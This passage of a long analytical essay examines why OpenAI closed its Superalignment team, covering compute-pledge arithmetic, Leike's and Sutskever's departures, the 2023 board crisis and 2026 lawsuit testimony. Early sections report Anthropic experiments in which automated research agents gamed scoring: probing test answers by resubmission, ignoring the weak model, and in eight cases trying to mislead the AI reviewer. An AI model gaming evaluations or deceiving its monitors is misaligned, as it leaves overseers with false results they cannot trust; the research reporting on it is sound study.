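In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested parts of the plan. Wen, Qiu and colleagues published the first experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in April. They took the problem the Superalignment team had set in 2023 and asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways for a weak model to train a strong one. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared what they found. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both the 2023 and 2026 projects.

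Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They did best when each started from a different, loosely described idea, and worse when the researchers told them which steps to follow.

The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 exaggerates how much better the agents were. The human researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers and see their score each time, so they could tailor their methods to the test. The methods' results on other tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems, still twice the human result. The second-best reached 0.75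 on maths but made the coding results worse.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released to customers, and found no significant improvement. Anthropic described this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list its PGR as 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 therefore seems not to have been tested on Sonnet 4, and the failure doesn't rule out that other methods would work on large models.

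The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually correct, so they ignored the weak model. Others found the right answer to a test question by changing only that answer, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to cheat, but they had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the results where they caught cheating.

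The second experiment, published in August, was closer to the alignment work that companies do on their own models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes to flatter them, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and trying them on a small model. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

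The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, including on tests the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the ten, the researchers compared these methods with ideas from 28 people who had published on the relevant problem. On average, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues rightly did not treat this as a direct contest. The human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The scoring also put untested ideas at a disadvantage, because a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of the main tests. For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human idea to start from and let others choose their own. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that the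 agents did not need expert guidance on problems of this kind.

Monitoring software found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed proposals. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers could count only the cheating they caught. Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the suspicious cases, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots.

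Chen and colleagues then tried something close to the plan's fourth step. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is an impressive result for one AI working from about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, the audit covered only the ten behaviours, and the two models were close in ability.

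These experiments support Leike's view that AI can do a lot of useful alignment research, at least when people can score the results. They don't address Bowkis and colleagues' argument, which is about work that people can't score. Even PGR depends on researchers having the correct answers, which they won't have for tasks beyond human ability. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not extend to such work. They also warned that some failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, which would slow experiments and could leave alignment behind capabilities.

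The plan's first step was to train a model on work that people can't reliably judge, and Leike had wanted to know by mid-2025 how to do that. Anthropic worked on the problem for much of that year and made little progress. The Superalignment team might have done better with the compute it was promised, but it would probably have missed this milestone too.

### Doubts about the plan at OpenAI

The plan's weaknesses explain the closure only if the people who closed the team believed the plan was weak and acted for that reason, and there is no public evidence that they did. The main objections appeared within days of the launch in July 2023, and OpenAI went ahead with the team. In December the company promoted the weak-to-strong paper and launched its grants programme at the same time. It closed the team five months later without saying that the approach had failed.

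OpenAI also kept the central idea of the team's plan, since it has a 2028 goal of building an automated AI researcher. It would be odd to close the team because automated research looked hopeless and then make automated research a central goal of the company. This doesn't prove that managers believed in the team's plan, because they could have doubted that such a system would solve alignment and wanted it for other research.

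Some people on the team had doubts too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI named as a contributor to the launch announcement, wrote in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that this kind of approach "might well not work" and should not be the only plan. In 2024, after leaving the company, he wrote in the *Superalignment* chapter of Situational Awareness that he was optimistic about muddling through but wanted much more ambitious efforts. He wanted more people to work on the problem, so his doubts were not an argument for closing the team.

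The plan may also have made the team easier to close. If the same automated researcher can work on both alignment and capabilities, a manager might see little need for a separate alignment team to develop it. This explanation would fit OpenAI's statement that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, but nobody at the company has publicly given it as a reason.

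## The case that commercial priorities starved the team

Nobody at OpenAI has said that doubts about the research plan led to the closure. Leike said publicly that he resigned because he thought OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety and because his team had struggled to get enough compute. Other people who knew the team's work have supported his account of the compute shortage, but there is much less evidence that prioritizing products caused it.

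### Leike's resignation statement

Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on 17 May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point", as Goldman and Kahn reported. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces more of what he wrote. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects of AI on society. He did not think the company was on course to get these problems right.

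In two complaints that became famous, Jan Leike said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that OpenAI's attention to safety had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike complained about his team's lack of compute over a few months and, separately, about how the whole company had prioritized products for several years. People tend to combine the two complaints into a claim that products took his team's chips. He may well have believed that, but he didn't write it.

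In the summer of 2023, Leike expected commercial pressure to come when a model was close to release. He asked Filan to imagine a model that was probably aligned and would earn a billion dollars a week once released. The pressure to release it would grow with every week that worried experts asked for more time. In 2024 his team ran into trouble at a much earlier stage, while it was still trying to do its research.

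He had also told Filan that AI companies had a reason to invest in work like RLHF because it made models much more valuable commercially. But the Superalignment team was working on what he described to Wiblin as "alignment problems that we don't really have yet". Solving them would probably have earned OpenAI very little for years. So a company that divided its chips according to what customers would soon pay for would have given this team few, even if nobody in charge was hostile to safety.

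### What the team received

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn published the most detailed account of the team's resources, based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with its work.

OpenAI gave its teams compute through a quarterly budget, and researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chip capacity between budget meetings. According to the sources, the Superalignment team's budget never came close to the promised 20%, and senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests.

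Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. The sources said other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, were involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but there is no public detail about those ideas.

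All the sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or the OpenAI shares they had already earned. At the time, the company made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. The sources had a good reason to hide their names, but their anonymity means that readers can't tell how many of them had seen the budget themselves and how many had heard about it from colleagues.

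One former member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, spoke under his own name. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, and later that year he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there had been "a decision to not keep that commitment". He said the company had used the 20% commitment to recruit people, and had made it publicly because it recognised that something, "like a new product", would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research. He said that this was what had happened.

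Aschenbrenner had a grievance against OpenAI, which said it had fired him for leaking. He said that the document in question was harmless and that a memo he had written about poor security was a major reason for his firing. But he was free to say what he liked, because he had turned down close to a million dollars in shares rather than sign the exit agreement. The bigger problem is that his evidence is vague. He did not say who made the decision or when, and he raised the subject by mentioning press reports about the compute, so he may have been partly repeating them. He also said that people could reasonably disagree about how much compute the team deserved, but he objected to OpenAI making a public promise and then not keeping it.

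I would still want to know how often other teams' flex requests succeeded.

 

Whether the refusals show that this team ranked low, or only that OpenAI was short of chips, depends on whether managers refused it far more often than others or refused nearly everybody. Kahn's sources gave neither that comparison nor a figure for how much compute the team actually had.

### How much a fifth was

Whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends on what the 20% meant. One source told Kahn there was never a clear way to calculate it. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or the schedule that left most of the compute until the fourth year.

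Leike told both interviewers that "compute secured to date", the total that the 20% was a share of, covered everything OpenAI had access to in July 2023 plus everything it had ordered. If, for simplicity, the ordered chips all arrive at once and OpenAI's fleet of chips then doubles every year, a fleet of size S in the first year grows to 2S in the second, 4S in the third and 8S in the fourth, where S is that total. The table shows the share of the whole fleet that would go to alignment each year.

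| What the pledge might mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of S every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| A fifth of S, spread evenly over four years | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| 1% of S a year for three years, then the rest | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% |

In the third year, for example, alignment gets 0.2S, which is 5% of the 4S fleet. In the bottom row, OpenAI still owes 17% of S when the fourth year begins, but by then that is only about 2% of the fleet.

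This imaginary fleet provides 15S of computing over the four years. A fifth of S every year adds up to 0.8S, or about 5% of the total. The other two schedules each add up to 0.2S, or about 1.3%. So OpenAI could have kept even the most generous version of its promise and spent about 95% of its compute on other things. Many people thought it had promised more than that. Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources.

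Kahn's sources measured the team's shortfall against S, so if OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of S every year, it was breaking that promise for as long as the team existed.

If OpenAI had promised 5% of S a year, the sources' statement doesn't show whether it kept that promise, because a team that got the full 5% would still not be close to 20%. Only a figure below 5% would show that OpenAI fell short. And if OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, nothing it did before May 2024 could prove a breach, provided the team got its 1%.

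Even the most generous version of the pledge leaves OpenAI some excuse for a slow start, because the compute it had secured included chips that had not arrived. If half of that compute was still on order in July 2023, a fifth of the total would have been 40% of the chips OpenAI was running, and it could hardly have handed those over at once. The pledge also allowed other teams to use some of the compute. Leike told Wiblin that his team might develop a method, and that another team that was good at running things at scale might then spend much of the 20% on it. People who knew only the Superalignment team's budget could not say how much other teams had spent on the problem.

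The refused flex requests are better evidence against OpenAI, because they don't depend on how anyone calculates the 20%. In 2023 Wiblin asked what would happen if the team used up its share. Leike was "pretty confident" that the team could make a strong case for a lot more if it had a good plan for spending it. He added that "we've mostly won" if the team only had to ask for more chips to reach a solution. Less than a year later, managers were turning down his team's requests while it was still far below 20%, which was not the arrangement Leike had described.

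But he had attached the condition that the team have a good plan. Managers may have thought some of its proposals were not worth the chips. There is no public evidence that they did, but the sources did not report what reasons the team was given.

The team could also have received much less than it was promised and still had more compute than OpenAI's earlier alignment researchers. When one of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on capabilities much faster than on alignment, Leike replied that the better comparison was with what it had spent on alignment before. He said the pledge was "not just like a 3x" increase, but a lot more.

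### Where the chips went instead

OpenAI needed compute to run ChatGPT, train larger models and supply its other research teams. If managers refused the team's requests so that they could run or launch products, that was commercial pressure, but if they gave the chips to another research team with a more promising idea, that was ordinary competition for a budget, which happens in universities too.

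Training larger models is harder to classify. OpenAI sells access to its models, so a larger model is partly a future product. But the company also existed to build AGI, and the Superalignment plan depended on someone building a model that could do alignment research. Leike accepted that OpenAI had good reason to use its chips for training. When Filan asked why the figure was 20% and not, say, 80%, he replied that people could question whether OpenAI could realistically deliver a much larger share, since developing state-of-the-art models takes a lot of compute.

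All of this could be called commercial, with some justification, because a company competing for customers trains larger models to win them. But if commercial pressure includes every use of chips that might one day earn money, it covers nearly everything an AI company does, and no evidence could count against the claim that it starved the team.

The public evidence doesn't show which of these uses took priority. McGrew, who ran research, delivered the refusals, which may suggest that the team was competing with other research projects. But executives could have set aside chips for products first and left the research teams to share what remained. Aschenbrenner came closest to blaming products, but he mentioned a new product as an example of what tends to seem urgent and did not connect it to any particular refusal. OpenAI was certainly busy with products, and it demonstrated GPT-4o, a new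 model with speech features, in the same week that Sutskever and Leike left. A list of the flex requests that managers approved and refused, with the purpose of each, would be much stronger evidence.

Altman has defended OpenAI's commercial side by arguing that it pays for everything else. In court in May 2026, he said that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This is a reasonable answer to the claim that OpenAI should not have sold products at all. Without investors and customers, OpenAI would have had far fewer chips, and a fifth of them would have been a much smaller amount. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the pledge, which covered chips that OpenAI had already obtained or ordered. OpenAI could have kept that promise without raising more money, though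 it would have had to give up other uses of those chips.

### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Altman was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, xAI. Musk accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich themselves. On 7 May, Musk's lawyers called as a witness Rosie Campbell, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024.

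Campbell testified that when she joined OpenAI, people there commonly talked about AGI and safety, and the company was very focused on research. "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization," she said, as TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Her testimony supports Leike's complaint about the company's culture, and OpenAI's side could question her about it in court.

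Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that significant funding was probably necessary. She also accepted that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Leike would have disagreed. He told Filan that his team needed so much compute because its main bet was to "turn compute into alignment".

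Campbell worked on AGI readiness, not on the Superalignment team. That work dealt with the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, including the danger that a few companies would hold too much power. Her testimony was about the company's direction, and neither account of it includes a description of how managers divided the chips.

Piedmont Exedra also reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and Superalignment. The date is wrong for Superalignment, which OpenAI had already closed that May. The reporter may have conflated the two closures.

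Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who sits on OpenAI's board, disagreed with her when he testified for OpenAI. He said that in his experience the company had not "prioritized profit over safety", according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). He told the court that about 200 people worked on safety there. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, three months after the team closed, so his experience doesn't cover the period in dispute. The safeguards he described, such as safety training and monitoring how people use released models, also differ from research on systems that don't exist yet.

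On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its finding and dismissed the case. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding. Musk said he would appeal.

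Musk's lawyers had also alleged that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The jury did not decide that either. Even a ruling on the merits might have revealed little about Superalignment, because a jury could have decided the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment without considering how much compute the team received.

### From a shortage to a closure

*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) makes the boldest version of the commercial case, arguing that OpenAI probably gave up safety for profit. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, published it five days after OpenAI confirmed the closure, and he argued by ruling out the alternatives. If the team had become unnecessary, Sutskever and Leike could have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable, so they had no need to pretend that the danger was real. If the company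 had only ever talked about extinction as marketing, the message was poorly suited to selling a product. And if OpenAI's leaders had honestly changed their minds about the danger, ten months was far too short a time to justify closing the team.

Salib's argument works well against the idea that the team was obsolete, but it is less convincing about profit because he left out other explanations. Managers could have taken the risks seriously and still thought that this team was a poor use of chips or that other teams could do the work better. They could also have stopped trusting its leaders. Salib also argued that people worried about AI would leave OpenAI only if it had clearly abandoned safety work, since it was arguably the best place to do that work. But Leike went on to do alignment research at Anthropic, which also had advanced models to study, so he could have left simply because he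 thought he could do the work better there.

The shortage of chips explains Leike's resignation better than it explains OpenAI's decision to disband the team. He said he left over the company's priorities, and not getting the chips he was promised was an obvious reason to leave. OpenAI could have appointed a new leader and kept the team. Its managers may have seen little reason to do so because the company was already refusing the team's requests, but this is a guess.

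Commercial priorities alone also don't easily explain the timing. ChatGPT was already a huge success when OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, and by Leike's account safety had been losing out to products for years. The company made its pledge despite that pressure. If the pressure ended the team, it must have grown much stronger within ten months, or something else must have made the team less able to resist it. Five of the sources told Kahn that the trouble getting compute got worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, although another said it had been there from the start.

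## The case that the 2023 board crisis ended it

The attempt to remove Altman came between the team's launch and its closure, so it could explain why OpenAI promised the team so much in July 2023 but was refusing it chips a few months later. On this account, the team relied on Sutskever to win it resources. He stopped working at OpenAI after he helped fire Altman and the firing was reversed, and no one remaining on the team had enough influence to replace him.

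### Why Sutskever turned on Altman and then backed down

Sutskever explained under oath in Musk's lawsuit why he thought the board should fire Altman, in a deposition in October 2025 and in court in May 2026. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which reproduces part of his testimony, he waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. In court, he said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

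Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's firing, but they threatened to resign in large numbers, and OpenAI's backer Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman. Three days after the firing, Sutskever said he "deeply regrets" his role and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

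He explained in 2026 that he had wanted to save the company. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who briefly replaced Altman as chief executive, also said in recorded testimony that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She accused Altman of "creating chaos" and of sometimes deceiving her, but had still wanted him to remain chief executive.

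Altman was back within days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

### How losing Sutskever could have ended the team

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was its chief scientist and one of the directors who oversaw Altman before the crisis. The Information credited him with the company's biggest research breakthroughs. Few people there could have had a better chance of getting chips for a project that would earn nothing for years.

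Kahn's sources said that Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Some press reports had him leading the team remotely, but the sources denied this and said that he had no access to its work and no part in directing it after Thanksgiving (23 November). Time reported that people made memes about his absence from the office. He did not formally leave until May, so by the sources' account the team went almost six months without the help of one of its co-leaders.

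Sutskever's absence mattered because OpenAI set compute budgets for only a quarter at a time, so somebody had to keep persuading managers to provide the chips pledged in July. According to Kahn's sources, he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to do that successfully. If the budgets followed calendar quarters, managers set the ones starting in January and April 2024 after he had gone.

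Leike, who was not a founder and had never sat on the board, was left to argue for compute without Sutskever. When Leike resigned in May 2024, the team lost its remaining leader. OpenAI could have appointed another, but a new leader would have had to argue for compute in the same budget meetings with less experience of the team's work.

If OpenAI began to dissolve the team weeks before the resignations, as it told reporters, Leike's departure did not set off the closure. The loss of Sutskever could still explain it, because a team with no powerful defender is easier to dissolve. This explanation fits both accounts of the order of events, so establishing the order would do little to test it.

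It is also unclear whether Sutskever chose to stay away or the company shut him out, and Kahn did not report which. If managers shut him out, they knowingly left the team without its sponsor. If he chose to stay away, he was partly responsible for the damage, although managers could still have found the team another sponsor.

Sutskever has not blamed the crisis or the shortage of chips for his departure. In his deposition, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and he has since founded one. When he left, he said he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", as Hetzner reported. He had some reason to be tactful, since his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion by May 2026 and he said in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he still accused Altman of lying, so he may have meant what he said about leaving.

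### When the shortage began

The strongest evidence for this explanation is that five sources told Kahn the shortage got worse after the crisis. One other source said the shortage had existed from the start.

If the single source is right, the team could not get enough compute even when Sutskever, one of its leaders, was chief scientist and a board member. His influence would then have been less valuable than his colleagues thought, and the crisis would have made an existing weakness worse. The original cause would have to be something else, such as product demands or the way OpenAI divided its chips.

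If the shortage began in November, the crisis looks like the main cause. OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT in the summer of 2023, and the team's plan and deadline stayed the same after the crisis, but its access to Sutskever changed.

The two accounts are closer than they first appear. The five sources said the problems "worsened", which suggests there were some already. The team could have been short of chips in the autumn, and the shortage could have become much worse by the spring. Leike's resignation posts fit this reading, since he complained about both a few bad months and a much longer disagreement over priorities.

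The five-to-one majority among the sources is also weak evidence, because they all knew the same team's work and may have formed their view of the crisis by talking to each other. A single source who had seen every quarterly budget would be more reliable than five who had only heard about the refusals.

Even if access to compute did get much worse after November, the crisis may not have been the reason. The board fired Altman only 135 days after the team's launch, and another 182 days passed before OpenAI confirmed the closure. If managers set budgets by calendar quarter, they would have drawn up only one new budget before the firing, for the quarter starting in October. The team was still recruiting then, and Leike had said in July that it had yet to work out how to use a large amount of compute well, so it probably had few large requests for managers to refuse. By January the team had published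 its first major paper and probably had larger experiments in mind. Managers might have refused more of its requests that winter even if Sutskever had still been at work.

Sutskever's deposition suggests another possibility, that he was losing influence before the crisis. In his memo, he complained that Altman was undermining him and setting Pachocki, his eventual successor, against him. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. The team depended on Sutskever from its launch in July 2023, and he already wanted Altman gone by then, since he had wanted it for at least a year by November.

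An early shortage would then fit the sponsor explanation better than it seems to, because the team might have had a weak sponsor in the autumn and none in the winter. But nothing in the testimony connects the rivalry with Pachocki to the team's compute. Most likely, chips were scarce from the beginning and losing Sutskever made them harder to get, but how much harder is unknown.

### Whether managers distrusted the team

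Sutskever's absence could have hurt the team even if nobody at OpenAI held the crisis against it. A harsher version of the explanation is that managers came to see the team as disloyal. The main evidence for this is Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his own firing.

In spring 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, though it was not clear what they had leaked. One was Aschenbrenner, whom the report described as an ally of Sutskever. The other was Pavel Izmailov, a lead author on the team's weak-to-strong paper, who had since worked on reasoning.

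Aschenbrenner's account, which Transformer summarised from his interview with Patel, begins several months earlier. After a major security incident, he sent some board members his security memo, in which he had called OpenAI's protection against the theft of its models and research secrets "egregiously insufficient", and the company gave him a formal warning. OpenAI later objected to a planning document he had shared with outside researchers, a practice he said was normal at the time. He said the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, although it had already published its four-year goal for alignment. He also said OpenAI told him it would have given him only another warning if he had not written the memo.

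Aschenbrenner said that before OpenAI fired him, a lawyer asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

If Aschenbrenner remembered those questions correctly, someone at OpenAI had at least wondered whether the team's loyalties were connected to the crisis. But a lawyer investigating a leak might ask about loyalty anyway, and Aschenbrenner is the only source for the conversation. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. Aschenbrenner himself mostly blames the security memo, which was a separate dispute.

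Kahn's sources connected the refusals of compute with Murati and McGrew, who were unlikely people to punish a team because its leader had complained about Altman. Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, in which he also suggested that the board talk to McGrew. Murati did want Altman to stay, and either executive could have been carrying out Altman's wishes. But about two weeks after Altman formally returned, OpenAI promoted the team's paper and launched the grants programme, which would be strange if it had decided to get rid of the team.

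The timing in 2024 is more suggestive. Altman rejoined the board in March, after an investigation of the crisis ended and the directors expressed full confidence in him. The two firings became public in the following weeks, and OpenAI says it began to dissolve the team before mid-May. Managers may have waited until his position was secure to make changes, but no public evidence links these events.

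Other safety researchers left without being fired. William Saunders left earlier in the year, and Daniel Kokotajlo quit in April. Kokotajlo told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. Kahn counted at least six departures in the preceding months besides Sutskever and Leike, but these researchers came from several teams, so the number overstates Superalignment's losses. About 25 people remained in May, enough to continue the work if OpenAI had wanted to.

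### Whether the firing was about safety or products

Someone who blames commercial pressure could reply that the crisis was itself a fight over commerce. If the board fired Altman for selling AI too fast, and the team then suffered because he won, commercial pressure would still have ended the team's work, by way of the crisis.

Early press reports supported this reading. The day after Altman's firing, Fortune (2023) cited anonymous sources who had told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how quickly to commercialise AI and how to limit its potential harm to the public. The Information reported that the firing followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough.

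The directors who voted to remove Altman have mostly talked about his honesty. One of them, Helen Toner, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). In an interview two years earlier, she had also accused him of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024). Sutskever made the same charge in his memo, and Altman denied it in court.

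The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale also attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

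OpenAI had an interest in this result because the company was keeping Altman and selling products. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors who oversaw the investigation, but that he was too far removed from it to judge its integrity. According to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), former directors were still arguing in May 2024 that safety concerns had made the firing necessary, and the new board cited the review in its reply in *The Economist*.

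In one episode, questions about honesty and products are hard to separate. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review, according to Peters, in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied*. Sutskever included the allegation in his memo, but he had heard it from Murati and did not check it with the lawyer concerned. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, Sutskever said he did not know.

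A director could have objected to this because Altman had lied to a colleague, or because he was trying to release a product without a safety check. Sutskever's memo classed it as lying. An extract from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, summarised by Slashdot, put more emphasis on the product's release, saying that Altman seemed to be avoiding safety processes to save time. It also reported that Sutskever told three directors he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". That is a safety concern about whether Altman could be trusted with power, which could have arisen even at a company with nothing to sell. Much of the memo's other evidence concerned rivalries among executives.

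The firing was therefore probably not just a dispute about products, though the pressure to release them may have given Altman a motive for some of what the directors complained about. Even if products had been the whole dispute, the crisis would still have deprived the team of its sponsor, Sutskever, which ordinary commercial pressure had not done. If he had never moved against Altman, OpenAI would have had the same customers and investors, and the team would probably still have had his sponsorship in January 2024.

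Commercial pressure had a clearer influence on how the crisis ended. Investors wanted Altman back, and Microsoft's offer of jobs let employees threaten to leave together without giving up their work. Without that offer, the board might have held out, and Sutskever might have kept his board seat and his job.

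## OpenAI's account that the work was reorganised, not abandoned

OpenAI's management says the company closed one team in May 2024 but continued the work by moving the researchers into the rest of its research organisation. This claim is easier to test than the other explanations because, if it is right, the research should have continued.

### The reply to Leike

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike on Saturday 18 May 2024, the day after he explained his resignation. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) treated their statement as a response to the week's departures. In the full text, reproduced on a web forum as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, they agreed that the future would be harder than the past and listed scalable oversight, one of the team's subjects, among the hard problems still to solve.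 They promised to keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales" and said they would accept later releases if models were not safe enough.

They argued mainly that nobody can imagine every future scenario, so OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. Calling the Superalignment team's work theoretical is a little unfair, because the team's main paper reported experiments on existing models.

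The reply did not mention the 20% pledge, the refused requests for chips or the closure of the team. In a separate post, Altman conceded that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do".

Three days later, OpenAI (2024) said in a safety update for a summit in Seoul that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" and that investment in it would only increase. One of the ten practices listed in the update was alignment and safety research, but the examples were about making current models more reliable and harder to trick into breaking their rules. Neither statement mentioned the July 2027 deadline.

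OpenAI moved the people who had not resigned to other groups and named John Schulman, a co-founder who had helped create ChatGPT, to lead its alignment research. Sutskever didn't join in Leike's criticism. In his farewell message he endorsed Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki (Hetzner, 2024).

### Spreading the researchers out

A good argument for this arrangement is that most alignment methods change how a model is trained, and the people who train it decide what data it learns from and which behaviour earns a reward. A separate alignment team has to persuade them to adopt each idea. Researchers who work alongside the training staff can try an idea on the newest model and, if it fails, find out quickly and try again. They may also get chips more easily, since their experiments belong to a project that managers already want to fund.

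In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes contrasted the new structure with keeping the researchers "cloistered", but he thought critics had good reason to doubt that it would give safety enough priority.

The argument against this arrangement is that nobody is then responsible for the long-term problem. A group that has to finish a model by the spring will naturally work on that model's faults and can keep postponing research that might produce results in five years. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which executives lose enthusiasm for a team set up to prevent harm, cut its funding, dissolve it in a reorganisation after staff complain, and announce that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

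Tight feedback loops also can't reveal a problem that current models don't have. Tests on models whose answers people can still judge would give little warning of what happens when models produce answers that people can't judge.

At the end of May 2024, OpenAI created a safety and security committee to make recommendations on all its projects. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) noted that the committee's leaders were board members, including Altman, which raised concerns about the company policing itself. The committee could review releases, but a group of directors could not replace a research team.

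### Whose 20% it was

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman, asking first whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They cited the launch announcement and Kahn's report that the team had never received that share.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company was keeping the promise (NDTV, 2024). His letter said the promise was always meant to apply to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team". Altman posted much the same thing the next day.

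| Version | A fifth of what | For what | Over how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, July 2023 | The compute secured by then | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
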